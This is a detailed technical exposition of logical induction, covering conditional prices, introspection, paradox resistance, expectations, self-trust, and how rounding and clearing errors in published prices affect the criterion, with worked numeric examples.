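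The market still dominates the hypotheses included in the class. In this example, the market gives every string at least w times the probability that a given automaton gives it. More generally, the published proof still works if any one computable hypothesis μ replaces M. A class that contains the resulting trader therefore guarantees P∞(σ) ≥ c · μ(σ) for some c above 0. If μ gives every beginning of the true sequence a probability of at least 1/1,000 and c is also 1/1,000, the market's conditional price for the correct next bit is below 50 cents for fewer than 20 bits. This argument gives no bound for hypotheses outside the class.

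### Conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition on a sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted, while dogmatic beliefs can cause problems. They define the conditional price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1, and set it to 1 if the price of ψ is 0.

If a market is a logical inductor for some theory, its prices conditional on a sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the theory plus ψ (*closure under conditioning*). The result also holds for a list of conditions that an efficient program can write, with the market conditioned on the first n of them on day n. All the other guarantees therefore apply to conditional prices.

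The proof turns a trader that exploits the conditional prices into a new trader that exploits the original market. Suppose ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 25 cents. Whenever the conditional trader buys a share of φ, the new trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells a quarter of a share of ψ. Together, these two trades cost nothing. If ψ is false, both positions are worthless. If ψ is true, the new trader gains 75 cents when φ is true and loses 25 cents when φ is false, the same as the conditional trader.

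On some days the market may price "φ and ψ" above ψ. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12, but the conditional price is capped at $1. A conditional trader that buys φ for $1 can't profit, so the copy reduces such purchases continuously to zero as the ratio rises above 1. The range over which it does this shrinks fast enough that the copy falls behind by less than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or less than $1 in total. If the conditional trader sells φ, the copy sells at the higher ratio and does at least as well.

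When the list of conditions grows, a world may satisfy the first 50 and violate the 51st. The copy's trades match the original's while it conditions on the first 50, and its later trades are worth nothing in that world, so its possible loss there is also bounded.

The copy also divides by the price of the condition, so that price must stay above some ε. For a single fixed ψ, convergence and non-dogmatism ensure this on all but finitely many days. For a growing list, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the limit price of the conjunction of the first n conditions above some ε, and preemptive learning then keeps its price on day n above some ε on all but finitely many days. On the remaining days, the proof changes the price of the condition to 1. Changing finitely many prices does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor, because a trader can have the changed prices written into its program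 and trade as if they were real.

Whenever a trader class contains the original trader, it must also contain the copy. The copy has to trade in conjunctions, include two sentences where the original included one, and replace each price in the original's formula with a ratio of two prices, capped at 1. (The paper prints the maximum of the ratio and 1, but the cap requires the minimum.) Limiting traders to one sentence per order or to piecewise-linear formulas excludes the copy. Limiting them to recent prices does not, because the copy uses prices from the same days as the original.

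Speed matters only when the list of conditions grows. A single fixed condition lengthens each price in the formula by a fixed amount, so the copy of a linear-time trader still runs in linear time. If the first n conditions together take n characters to write, each price may become about n characters longer, and the copy may need about n² steps. The published proof of preemptive learning also needs more than linear time. Adding conditions more slowly avoids both problems for a linear-time market. On days 2ⁿ, the market withstands polynomial-time traders, so the theorem applies on those days if the market is conditioned on only the first n sentences on day 2ⁿ.

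A fixed list of traders can fail even with one condition. If the traders deal only in φ and "not φ", the market can price ψ at 50 cents and both "φ and ψ" and "not φ and ψ" at 0. Both φ and "not φ" then have a price of 0 conditional on ψ, so a trader that buys one share of each gains $1 every day. No trader on the list can exploit the original market this way, because none of them deals in the conjunctions. The designer would have to add a copy of each trader for every condition the system will use.

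Where closure under conditioning holds, one market can be used for many theories. *Universal inductors* describes logical inductors whose prices each day form a probability distribution over infinite bit sequences. *What are universal inductors again* explains how to assign bits to the sentences of a theory such as Peano arithmetic or set theory, condition on the bits of the theorems proved so far, and read off the probabilities of the other sentences. Since each day's prices are coherent, "φ and ψ" is never priced higher than ψ, and the copying trader doesn't need the cutoff.

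## Beliefs about the market's own prices

Anyone can check a claim about the market's own prices by running the program that computes them for long enough, whereas no calculation can settle the undecidable sentences of the previous section. But some claims about prices affect what they describe. One example is the claim "this claim's price today is below 80 cents", which is true if the price is 70 cents and false if it is 90 cents.

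Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor gives such claims stable prices and prices other claims about today's prices accurately. They also prove that its prices today agree with the later prices it expects.

### How a sentence can mention a price

The theory must *represent computable functions*, which means that for every program that always finishes, it has a formula for the program and proves the correct output for each input. Peano arithmetic does this. A market is computable by definition, so "φ costs more than 70 cents on day 100" is a claim about a program's output, and the theory proves or refutes it. But there may be no program that computes the limit prices, so the theory may never settle whether the limit price of φ is above 70 cents, and the guarantees below don't cover that claim.

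A sentence about a market price can be short even when the price takes a lot of computation to find. The sentence contains the market's program, φ and the number of the day. The program never changes, so a claim about φ's price on day 10¹⁰⁰ is only about 100 characters longer than a claim about its price on day 1.

A trader's formula can also use today's price directly, whereas the deductive process can settle a claim about the price on day n only by reproducing the market's calculation, which may take until long after day n. A trader can therefore buy "φ costs more than 70 cents today" only on days when it is true, without repeating that calculation.

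### Introspection

Let φₙ be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write, and let ψₙ be the claim that the price of φₙ on day n lies between a and b. The bounds a and b may change daily and may depend on the market's prices. Let δₙ be any margin that shrinks to zero and that an efficient program can compute. By the *introspection* theorem, if the price of φₙ is inside the range by more than δₙ, then the price of ψₙ on day n is close to $1. If the price of φₙ is outside the range by more than δₙ, then the price of ψₙ is close to $0. The error shrinks to zero as n grows.

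With a margin of 1 cent, for example, the claim "φₙ costs more than 70 cents today" has a price near $1 when φₙ costs 72 cents and near $0 when φₙ costs 68 cents. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the claim's price when φₙ costs 70.5 cents, because that is within 1 cent of the threshold.

The published proof applies affine coherence, but a small change to the provability trader is enough. Let the trader buy

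(1 − U) · (buy signal for ψₙ) · (range signal)

shares of ψₙ, where U is again the number of shares it has not yet confirmed. The range signal is 0 unless the price of φₙ is between a and b, and it rises to 1 as the price moves δₙ inside the range. The trader therefore buys ψₙ only when ψₙ is true, which makes every purchase a purchase of a theorem, and the earlier proof applies. A matching trader sells ψₙ when the price of φₙ is outside the range.

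Each order includes only one sentence, because the trader reads the price of φₙ without trading it. A class with n² steps a day contains both traders when the sentences are short. Traders in a class restricted to piecewise-linear formulas can use the smallest of the three factors instead of their product.

### The sentence "my price today is below 0.8"

Let χₙ be the claim that χₙ costs less than 80 cents on day n. Such a sentence exists for every n by Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard technique for making sentences refer to themselves. *Paradox resistance* is the guarantee that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The same holds for any other rational threshold between $0 and $1.

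Two traders, a buyer and a seller, enforce this. If the price is below 80 cents, χₙ is true, so the buyer gains more than 20 cents per share. If the price is above 80 cents, χₙ is false, so the seller keeps more than 80 cents per share. Each trader's order grows in proportion to the price's distance from 80 cents, from nothing at 80 cents to a full share at a distance of δ. With δ at 1 cent, if the price were 79 cents infinitely often, the buyer would repeatedly earn 21 cents per share. The buyer has to limit its unconfirmed shares, as the provability trader does, but its gain would still be unbounded.

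As with the earlier sentence about a price of 50 cents, continuity gives the market a price to settle on.

That price is very close to 80 cents. The published proof uses δ = 1/n on day n, but the argument works for any δ that an efficient program can write, including 2⁻ⁿ, which takes only about n digits. If the price were half of 2⁻ⁿ away from 80 cents infinitely often, a trader using this δ would trade up to half a share each time and gain at least 20 cents per share. So the distance must become smaller than any fixed fraction of 2⁻ⁿ, and rounding prices to whole cents would erase it and disrupt the balance.

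The price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader could sell shares at 80 cents each without ever having to pay out. By recurring unbiasedness, the fraction of true sentences keeps returning to 80%. At those times, the price has been slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five, and no efficient rule can reliably pick out the other days. Among days so far apart that traders can recalculate each old price before the next one, the fraction of true sentences converges to 80% by unbiasedness from feedback.

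Faster traders don't change this result. They can settle paradoxical sentences about a slower market's prices, as in the non-convexity example, but a market built against them still has paradoxical sentences about its own prices. Any reasonable class of traders includes the two above, so the market must price those sentences near 80 cents too.

### Expectations

Each sentence is simply true or false, so describing a number such as a later price takes several sentences. Let X be a *logical quantity*, meaning a number between 0 and 1 that some formula defines uniquely. The output of a program on input 7 is an example, as is the price of φ on day 200. The *expectation* of X with precision k is the average price of k threshold sentences:

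Eₖ(X) = (1/k) · [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k−1)/k")].

Suppose X is 0.37, k is 10 and the market prices all ten sentences correctly. The sentences "X > 0", "X > 0.1", "X > 0.2" and "X > 0.3" cost $1 each and the other six cost nothing, so the expectation is 0.4. In general, correct prices give an expectation that is at least X and less than X + 1/k.

A more familiar definition would multiply the price of "X lies in this interval" by the interval's lower end and add up the results. But until the market's prices reflect that X has only one value, "X is between 0.8 and 0.9" and "X is between 0.9 and 1" might both cost $1. The sum would then be at least 1.7, although X can't exceed 1. An average of prices avoids this problem because it always stays between 0 and 1.

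Garrabrant and colleagues use precision n on day n, a choice they call fairly arbitrary, and write Eₙ for the resulting expectation. They prove that the expectation of a fixed quantity converges and that the expectation of a sum approaches the sum of the expectations. They also prove that if a quantity equals 1 when φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, its expectation approaches the price of φₙ. The proofs replace each quantity with its threshold sentences, apply the corresponding theorem about bundles, and allow for a rounding error of at most 1/n.

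Changing the precision requires a separate lemma, because an expectation with precision 10 and one with precision 1,000 use different sentences. The lemma shows that they nearly agree on late days. The trader in the lemma's proof puts all the pairs of precisions it might need into one order, which includes about 1.5m² sentences on day m, or about 15,000 on day 100.

Introspection also holds for expectations. The price of φₙ on day n approaches Eₙ("today's price of φₙ"), and Eₙ(Xₙ) approaches Eₙ("today's expectation of Xₙ"). The second result is called *iterated expectations*. The traders must write n threshold sentences on day n, and a record of all their past orders contains about n²/2 references to such sentences. Writing that record takes slightly more than n² steps. With precision √n, the record would shrink to about n^1.5 references, and the rounding error would still go to zero.

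### Agreement with later prices

A Bayesian detective who expects tomorrow's evidence to show that Miss Scarlet is the murderer already believes it today. *No expected net update* is the corresponding guarantee for a logical inductor, whose prices also change because it has had longer to calculate. For any deferral function f, the price of φₙ on day n approaches

Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)").

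Suppose f(n) = 2n. If the market on day 100 expects φ₁₀₀ to cost 60 cents on day 200, its price on day 100 should already be about 60 cents. A more general version, *expected future expectations*, replaces φₙ with any quantity Xₙ.

Suppose instead that φₙ costs 30 cents on day n while the expectation of its later price, using ten thresholds, is 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of φₙ and sell a tenth of a share of each threshold sentence, which leaves it with 20 cents in cash. On day f(n), φₙ costs y. By introspection, the threshold shares it sold cost between y and y + 10 cents in total, apart from a shrinking error. The trader sells φₙ and buys back the threshold shares, so it keeps between 10 and 20 cents and holds no shares. It makes this profit whatever y is and whether or not φₙ is true.

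Like the betting trader for unbiasedness from feedback, this trader relies on other traders. It needs them to keep the threshold prices accurate on day f(n). Its closing order must also match its opening order, which depended on the prices on day n. A class of traders that can refer only to the last ten days of prices can therefore contain this trader when f(n) = n + 1 but not when f(n) = 2n.

The published proof works backwards from day f(n). On that day, the later price is the current price, so introspection makes the price of φₙ agree with the market's expectation of that price. But the sentences from day n refer to the day as "f(n)", while a claim about the current price uses the day's number, such as 200. The proof uses the expectation version of affine coherence to show that the market treats the two names alike. Preemptive learning then extends the agreement back to day n.

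### Recognizing day f(n)

As with the consistency sentences, a trader can write the threshold sentences on day n without calculating f(n), but it must recognize day f(n) when it arrives. On day m, it can run f on each input below m and check whether any gives m. The definition of a deferral function requires f(n) to be computable in time polynomial in f(n) so that this check takes polynomial time.

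The guarantee can fail without it. Let f(n) be whichever of days n + 1 and n + 2 has the higher price for φₙ. Suppose φₙ costs 50 cents through day n + 1, and on day n + 2 it costs $1 or nothing, each about half the time. Then the price on day f(n) is $1 about half the time and 50 cents otherwise, so an accurate expectation of that price is about 75 cents, although φₙ costs 50 cents on day n. A trader can't profit from this gap by buying φₙ and selling it on day f(n), because on day n + 1 it can't tell whether that day is f(n).

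A slower class of traders loses the guarantee for deferral functions that its members can't compute in time. Let f(n) be 2n or 2n + 1, depending on the output of the earlier rule R, which takes n³ steps. A quadratic-time trader has about 4n² steps on day 2n, so for large n it can't finish running R that day. It can't safely wait and close its position later, because the thresholds pay according to the price on day f(n), and φₙ may have a different price by the time the trader acts. Traders that buy theorems don't have this problem, since a late proof only delays their profit.

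For simple functions such as f(n) = 2n and f(n) = 2ⁿ, recognizing the day takes very little time. A linear-time market also satisfies the full guarantee when read only on days 2ⁿ, as long as the sentences refer to prices on those days.

The published proof has a small gap when f sends several values of n to the same day. The proof assigns only one sentence to each day m, but if f(n) is the next power of two, then φ₅, φ₆ and φ₇ are all assigned to day 8. The trader can handle them together by dividing its order among the mispriced sentences, with weights that depend continuously on the prices and add up to at most 1. The lemma on changing the precision uses the same method.

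### What small orders can enforce

The trader used to prove no expected net update must include φₙ and all the thresholds in one order. If an order can contain only ten sentences, it has room for only nine thresholds besides φₙ. The derivation below shows how much this limit weakens the guarantee.

Nine correct thresholds give an expectation between the later price and that price plus 1/9. When the trader buys φₙ and sells the thresholds, it can therefore lose up to 11 cents to rounding, so it is sure to profit only if the expectation exceeds the price of φₙ by more than that. In the opposite trade, rounding can only help it. The trader therefore keeps the expectation between the price of φₙ and about 11 cents above it. Moving each threshold to the middle of its interval would instead keep the expectation within about 6 cents of the price of φₙ.

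Pricing more thresholds doesn't necessarily help. Traders with two-sentence orders can keep the price of an extra threshold between the prices of its neighbors among the nine thresholds, but the gap stays about the same size. Trading 100 thresholds in batches over several days may not help either, because prices can move between batches.

Expectations of today's prices are easier to enforce. Unless today's price is very close to a threshold, it shows whether the sentence for that threshold is true, so each threshold can have its own trader with one-sentence orders. Together, these traders enforce the expectations to any fixed precision.

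Traders with a fixed limit on sentences per order don't enforce a precision that rises with n. Suppose a designer runs the market algorithm with traders limited to ten sentences per order, and pads the list with idle traders so that only about log₂ n active ones have joined by day n. On day one million, about 20 active traders cover at most 200 sentences, and the algorithm gives every other sentence a price of 0. Even a quantity that always equals 1 has an expectation of at most 200/1,000,000, or 0.0002. Eₙ is therefore useless, even though the market withstands the whole class because every active trader eventually joins. A designer who limits orders should fix the precision in advance.

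### Self-trust

If a reasoner learned that it would later consider φ at least 95% likely, it would be natural for it to consider φ at least 95% likely now. *Self-trust* makes a version of this precise. Let w be a smoothed test of whether the price of φₙ on day f(n) is above p. It is 0 up to p, rises linearly, and reaches 1 at p + δ. Let [φₙ] be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

Eₙ(w · [φₙ]) ≥ p · Eₙ(w) − (an error that shrinks to zero).

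Both p and δ may change from day to day, and p may depend on market prices. Dividing by Eₙ(w) turns the left side into something like the probability of φₙ given that its later price is above p. This is informative only if Eₙ(w) stays well above zero. For example, if both Eₙ(w) and the error are 0.001, the inequality holds even when the left side is 0.

Suppose p is 0.95, Eₙ(w) is 0.2 and the left side is 0.12 instead of at least 0.19. A trader can spend 12 cents on the thresholds for w · [φₙ] and, with the same scaling, sell 0.95 of a share of each threshold for w for 19 cents. If φₙ costs 97 cents on day f(n) and w is 1, the trader sells the first bundle for about 97 cents and buys back the second for about 95. If φₙ costs 90 cents, w is 0 and both bundles are nearly worthless. Either way, the trader keeps the initial 7 cents, apart from small errors.

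In the 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues note that the version with a sharp threshold is not quite desirable and that logical inductors don't satisfy it. The reason is a paradoxical sentence about a later day. Let φₙ be the claim that φₙ costs less than 80 cents on day f(n). By paradox resistance its price on that day is close to 80 cents, so by no expected net update its price on day n approaches 80 cents as well. The claim "φₙ costs at least 80 cents on day f(n)" is the negation of φₙ, so it costs about 20 cents on day n. Sharp self-trust would require

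P("φₙ, and φₙ costs at least 80 cents on day f(n)") ≥ 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16.

But the sentence on the left contradicts itself, so its price approaches 0. The sharp version is therefore wrong by 16 cents. A reasoner that learned the later price would be at least 80 cents would be right to conclude that φₙ was false.

Smoothing works by averaging over many sharp thresholds. At precision k, the first bundle consists of the claims "φₙ is true and costs more than q on day f(n)" for k values of q between p and p + δ. The price on day f(n) is a single number, so it can be extremely close to only one of these thresholds. The introspection guarantee applies to the others. The remaining threshold can cost the trader at most p/k, a bound that goes to zero as k grows. With k = 1, the smoothed version is the sharp one, so self-trust depends on large orders more than the other guarantees do.

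The smoothed version still allows a logical inductor's conditional probabilities to differ from its later prices for paradoxical sentences. The inductor assigns this φₙ a very low probability given that its later price is at least 80 cents, but a probability of about 80% given only that the later price is within a cent of 80 cents.

Reasoners that rely on proof alone face a stricter limit. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it also proves φ. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes this as a serious obstacle for earlier research on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion and should keep doing so over time. The paper credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility.

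### From the least demanding guarantee to the most

The table ranks the guarantees by what their traders need. All the traders must also track their open positions. The entries in the last column apply when each order is limited to ten sentences, and they omit errors that shrink to zero.

| Guarantee | Earlier results in the published proof | Trade on day n | Trade on day f(n) | Accuracy with ten sentences |
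|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox resistance | Affine coherence | One sentence, using its own price | None | Full |
| Introspection | Affine coherence | One sentence, using its own price and another | None | Full |
| Expectations of today's prices | Affine coherence for expectations | k thresholds | None | Any fixed precision |
| No expected net update | The row above, affine coherence and preemptive learning for expectations | φₙ against k thresholds | Recognize the day and reverse the trade | About 0.11 |
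| Self-trust | The same results as for no expected net update | k thresholds against k others | Recognize the day and reverse the trade | About 0.2 |

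## Errors in the published prices

A weak trader class allows markets that break some of the guarantees. A system can also break them by computing a true logical inductor's prices but publishing them inaccurately. The *price error* is the gap between a published price and the true inductor's price. Suppose first that this error never exceeds some fixed δ. For example, rounding to the nearest cent gives a δ of half a cent.

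Most guarantees then hold with a tolerance, which follows from adding up the possible errors.

| Guarantee | With errors up to δ | If δ is 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| The nth theorem's price on day n approaches $1 | It is at least 1 − δ in the limit | 99 cents |
| A fixed sentence's price converges | It ends up in a band 2δ wide | 2 cents |
| The prices of k exclusive and exhaustive sentences add up to $1 | Their sum is within kδ of $1 in the limit | 97 cents to $1.03 for three sentences |
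| If A always implies B, B costs at least as much as A | B costs at least as much as A minus 2δ in the limit | 2 cents |
| The expectation of a quantity converges | It ends up in a band 2δ wide | 2 cents |
| Today's price matches the expected later price | They differ by at most 3δ in the limit | 3 cents |

An expectation averages the prices of its threshold sentences, so its error stays below δ however many sentences it averages. The last row includes three errors: those in today's price, the expectation, and the later price that the expectation is about.

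The error in a sum of prices grows with the number of sentences. If 300 exclusive and exhaustive sentences each have a true price of a third of a cent, rounding to whole cents sets every price to zero. If there are 150, each with a true price of two-thirds of a cent, the rounded prices add up to $1.50 instead of $1. Dividing each price by the total would fix the second group, but the same sentence can belong to many groups with different totals.

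### Small probabilities

Errors affect conditional prices most because conditional prices are ratios. Suppose ψ has a true price of 5 cents and "φ and ψ" has a true price of 3 cents, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. If each published price can be off by up to 1 cent, the published ratio can be anywhere from 33 cents (2/6) to $1 (4/4).

In general, if ψ has price b and the true ratio is r, the published ratio can be too high by

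δ(1 + r)/(b − δ),

up to the cap of $1. To keep the ratio in this example accurate to 1 cent, the two prices have to be accurate to about 0.03 cents. After conditioning on seven independent sentences that cost 50 cents each, b is below 1 cent, so the published price of the condition may be 0. By definition, every sentence then has a conditional price of $1, including both φ and "not φ". A system can avoid this by calculating the ratio from the true prices and rounding only the result.

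Rounding also breaks non-dogmatism. If an undecidable sentence has a limit price of 0.4 cents, rounding reduces the price to zero. A trader can then take one share every day at no risk, and in a plausible world where the sentence is true, the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit.

Rounding can even guarantee a trader a profit. Suppose eight new symbols stand for unknown bits, and each of the 256 possible strings has a price of 1/256 of a dollar, or about 0.39 cents, before rounding. Rounding to whole cents makes every string free, although exactly one is correct. A trader that takes one share of each gains $1 in every world.

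A minimum price of half a cent doesn't solve the problem. There are 1,024 ten-bit strings, so one share of each would cost at least $5.12 in total. A trader could sell those shares and owe only $1. Non-dogmatism requires every string to have a positive price and coherence requires the prices to add up to $1, so the smallest price must keep shrinking as the strings get longer.

Relative errors do much less damage. Suppose every published price is within 1% of the true price, as it would be if the system stored a few significant digits and an exponent. The conditional price in the first example is then between about 58.8 and 61.2 cents. The prices of mutually exclusive and exhaustive sentences sum to within 1% of $1, however many sentences there are. No positive price becomes 0, and the Occam bound still holds with a constant 1% smaller. But a true price of 99.9 cents could become $1, so the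 system would also need to keep each price's distance from $1 accurate to within 1%.

### Accurate in the limit but exploitable

Suppose the largest price error across all sentences on day n shrinks to zero as n grows. The published prices then have the same limits as the true ones, so convergence, limit coherence, non-dogmatism and the Occam bound survive. Provability induction and preemptive learning also survive. Affine coherence survives for bundles whose numbers of shares don't depend on the market's prices. Introspection survives if its bounds also don't depend on the market's prices and its margins stay well above the errors (for example, three times as large).

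The published market can nevertheless fail the logical induction criterion. Suppose the deductive process has already proved a sentence φ, and the published price of φ on day n is 1 − 1/n dollars. This price approaches the correct value, $1, but a trader that buys one share a day gains 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars. The total is about $14 by day one million and grows without bound.

If the price is 1 − 1/n² instead, the same trader never gains more than $1.65. However, a trader that buys n shares on day n gains 1/n dollars that day, and its total gain is again unlimited. Traders can place much larger orders, because writing "2ⁿ shares" takes only about n binary digits. A trader that buys 2ⁿ shares on day n gains $1 every day even if the price is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

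The notation of Garrabrant and colleagues also lets a formula name an intermediate result and square it. Starting from 2, a formula can use n such lines to order 2^(2ⁿ) shares. A price below $1 would need more than 2ⁿ binary digits to withstand this order, or over 10³⁰ on day 100. The only practical price for a sentence that is already proved is therefore exactly $1. Rounding to whole cents helps here because it turns 99.9 cents into $1.

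Huge orders are useful only for bets without risk. If φ is not yet proved, buying 2ⁿ shares at 99 cents risks almost 2ⁿ dollars, and a trader with bounded losses can't keep taking that risk. The extreme precision is therefore needed only for settled sentences and for bundles whose shares cancel, such as a sentence and its double negation.

Capping orders at one share a day lowers the required precision. A buyer of the proved sentence can then gain no more than the sum of the errors, so an error of 1/n² on day n is small enough. On day one million, that error is a trillionth of a dollar, which takes about 40 binary digits to express. An order for 2ⁿ shares would require about a million digits.

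### Which proofs use large orders

Few of the guarantees rely on traders placing orders of much more than one share. The traders used to prove convergence, limit coherence, provability induction and pseudorandom frequencies never trade more than one share of any sentence in a day. In the lemma about return on investment, leftover trades from positions already counted as finished could pile up on one day. For preemptive learning, the trader can avoid this by counting a position as open until its last trade.

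The traders for undecidable sentences can place larger orders. By day one million, the combined trader for uniform non-dogmatism might buy about 120 shares at once, and the Occam trader might buy many sentences on the same day. But these traders exploit limit prices that are too low, and those low prices persist, so under a cap they can reach the same holdings by buying a little of each sentence every day.

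The trader for unbiasedness from feedback is harder to cap, because it stakes a fraction ε of its wealth on each bet and its wealth can grow exponentially. Suppose it stakes that fraction until the stake reaches one share, and then stakes one share per bet. Let V be its wealth and define

h = V if V is at least 1/ε, and h = (1 + ln(εV))/ε otherwise.

For ε up to 0.25, a bet of weight w changes h by w times the gain per share, minus at most εw. If the bias is below −3ε, the weighted gains per share add up to more than 3ε times the total weight. Subtracting ε times the total weight for these deductions, and the same amount for errors in the resale prices, leaves h at no less than ε times the total weight, minus a constant. The trader's wealth therefore still has no upper bound, and the guarantee survives. The cap does make the wealth grow linearly instead of exponentially. With ε = 0.1 and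 1,000 bets of weight 1, the capped trader has at least $100 minus a constant.

### Errors that reveal the truth

Small orders and small errors are still not enough if the errors depend on which sentences are true. One example uses the two markets from *the set of logical inductors is not convex*. On day n, P prices the self-referring sentence φₙ at about 50 cents, while the second market prices it close to its truth value. If a system publishes 99% of P's price plus 1% of the second market's, no price is more than 1 cent away from P's.

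The published price of φₙ is about 50.5 cents when φₙ is true and 49.5 cents when it is false. A trader that buys φₙ when its price is above 50 cents and sells it when its price is below 50 cents gains more than 49 cents per share. Calibration fails too, since nearly all the sentences with published prices between 50 and 60 cents are true.

The market can be exploitable even if the errors shrink to zero. If the second market has weight 1/n on day n, the published price is 1/(2n) dollars above or below 50 cents. A trader can multiply this difference by 2n and trade a full share each time. A weight of 2⁻ⁿ also works, because the multiplier takes only about n digits to write and P's own distance from 50 cents is much smaller than 2⁻ⁿ. With that weight, the market is still exploitable even though the errors have a finite sum and the orders never exceed one share.

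Recurring calibration and recurring unbiasedness are exceptions to the rule that limit results still hold when pricing errors shrink to zero. Both cover weightings that depend on the market's own prices, and such a weighting can use the published prices to pick out sentences that it couldn't pick out using the true prices. If a weighting depends only on the date, the bias still has a limit point at zero.

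Affine coherence fails in the same way when the number of shares in a bundle depends on the market's prices. Let the nth bundle be one share of φₙ minus 50 cents in cash if the published price of φₙ is above 50 cents, and 50 cents in cash minus one share of φₙ if it is below, switching smoothly between the two. For large n, the bundle is worth 50 cents whether φₙ is true or false, but its published price approaches zero.

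A designer can also rule out this kind of exploitation by limiting how steeply orders respond to prices. Suppose each order totals at most one share and depends only on the last ten days' prices. Suppose also that, for some constant L, changing those prices by at most x dollars changes the order by at most Lx shares. Replacing true prices with published ones then changes a day's gain by at most that day's largest error, plus L times the largest error in the last ten days. If the errors have a finite sum, so do these changes. Any such trader that exploits the published market would therefore also exploit the true one, which is impossible.

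The limits on memory and steepness are unnecessary if the errors follow an efficient continuous rule. For example, on day n a system might move each price towards 50 cents by a fraction 1/n² of the distance. A trader in the true market can calculate the published prices and copy any trader that uses them. If each order is for at most one share, the two traders' total gains differ by a finite amount.

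Because rounding is not continuous, traders can use self-referring sentences to exploit a market that rounds its prices to a fixed number of decimal places, so no such market is a logical inductor. Suppose a market publishes only whole cents, and let χₙ be the claim "χₙ has a published price below 79.5 cents on day n". If the price is 79 cents or less, χₙ is true and a buyer gains at least 21 cents per share. If it is 80 cents or more, χₙ is false and a seller keeps at least 80 cents per share. A price of 79.5 cents would stop both, but the market can't publish it. The same argument works for any fixed number of decimal places.

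### Ruined days

Errors in a market's prices, even large ones, do not affect whether it is a logical inductor if they occur on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *closure under finite perturbations*.

In the proof, the adapted trader's program contains the original prices for the affected days. This is necessary because a trader might buy a number of shares every day equal to the price of φ on day 1, so changing that price would change all its later orders. After the affected days, the adapted trader makes the same trades at the same prices as the original, so their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount.

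The proof assumes that finitely many numbers can describe the affected days. This is true for the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, which gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences each day. But their general definition of a market allows infinitely many nonzero prices on a single day, and then the theorem can fail. We can see this by changing only the day-1 prices of P from the previous example, setting the price of each φₙ to $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false. The new prices are computable because a long enough calculation settles each φₙ. On day n, φₙ costs about 50 cents, and a trader can look up its day-1 price and buy it only if it is true. If the trader also limits how many unconfirmed shares it holds, it exploits the market.

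The proof works if an efficient program can compute the replacement prices, as when a system sets every price on day 23 to 0.

The guarantee against traders with a ten-day memory doesn't depend on having the original prices, because changed prices stop affecting these traders' orders after ten days. But the guarantee can fail for a fixed list of traders. Suppose the only trader on the list looks up the day-1 price of "1+1=2" in dollars and buys that many shares of the sentence each day. If the price is 0 on day 1 and 50 cents every day after that, the trader never buys anything. If the day-1 price is changed to 50 cents, the trader buys half a share every day and exploits the market.

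Badly wrong prices on infinitely many days can make a market exploitable, even if those days are very rare. If a share of a proved sentence costs nothing on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a trader that buys one share whenever the price is low gains $1 each time. It has gained only $20 by day one million, but its total gain has no upper bound.

Closure under finite perturbations also means that a finite record of prices can't show that a system isn't a logical inductor. For any million days of published prices, with finitely many nonzero prices each day, some logical inductor has exactly the same prices on those days. A tester can still calculate how much particular traders would have gained by trading at those prices.

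## Errors in clearing the market

The errors in the previous section arise after a system has computed a true logical inductor's prices. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues also tolerates small errors while computing those prices. Each day it looks for prices at which its combined trader can't profit, but it accepts prices at which that trader can gain a tiny amount. A day's *clearing error* is the most that the trader can gain in any world from that day's trades.

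Clearing error is an amount of money, so it depends on the size of the orders as well as on the price error. If nobody trades a sentence, its price can be 10 cents off without causing any clearing error. If the combined trader orders a million shares of a true sentence priced a hundredth of a cent too low, the trader can gain $100.

### Prices that leave no profit

The combined trader's order is a formula, so the algorithm can work out how many shares it would buy or sell at any prices. To show that some prices leave it no profit, Garrabrant and colleagues define a *price-adjustment map*. For each sentence in the order, the map takes the current price and the number of shares that the trader would buy at current prices, and returns

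new price = old price + shares bought, cut off at 0 and 1.

A sale counts as a negative purchase, so it lowers the price. Adding shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the proof only uses the map to find prices that it leaves unchanged. The map leaves a sentence's price unchanged if the trader orders nothing, buys when the price is already $1, or sells when the price is already $0. The trader can't gain in any of these cases, because a share always pays between $0 and $1.

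Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The possible prices of m sentences form an m-dimensional cube, and the map is continuous because the trader's orders are continuous in the prices. The *fixed-point lemma* is the result that, on every day, there are prices at which the combined trader gains nothing in any world.

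Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find these prices, and applying the map repeatedly may not find them either. Suppose the only trader is the double-negation trader, which buys q − p shares of φ at price p and sells q − p shares of its double negation at price q. The map changes p to p + (q − p) = q and q to q − (q − p) = p, so it swaps the two prices. If they start at 30 and 70 cents, repeating the map would swap them forever, although it would leave any two equal prices unchanged.

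With only one price, the lemma has a much simpler proof. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer consider a forecaster who gives a probability for a yes-or-no event after a bettor has announced how much it will stake at each probability. If the stake is zero at some probability, the forecaster chooses that one. If the bettor would always bet on the event, the forecaster says 1, and if it would always bet against, the forecaster says 0. The bettor's capital never grows, whether or not the event happens. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version of this result for events with more than two outcomes. In logical induction, the order for one sentence can depend on the prices of many others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out, this is why the construction needs Brouwer's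 theorem and orders that are continuous in the price.

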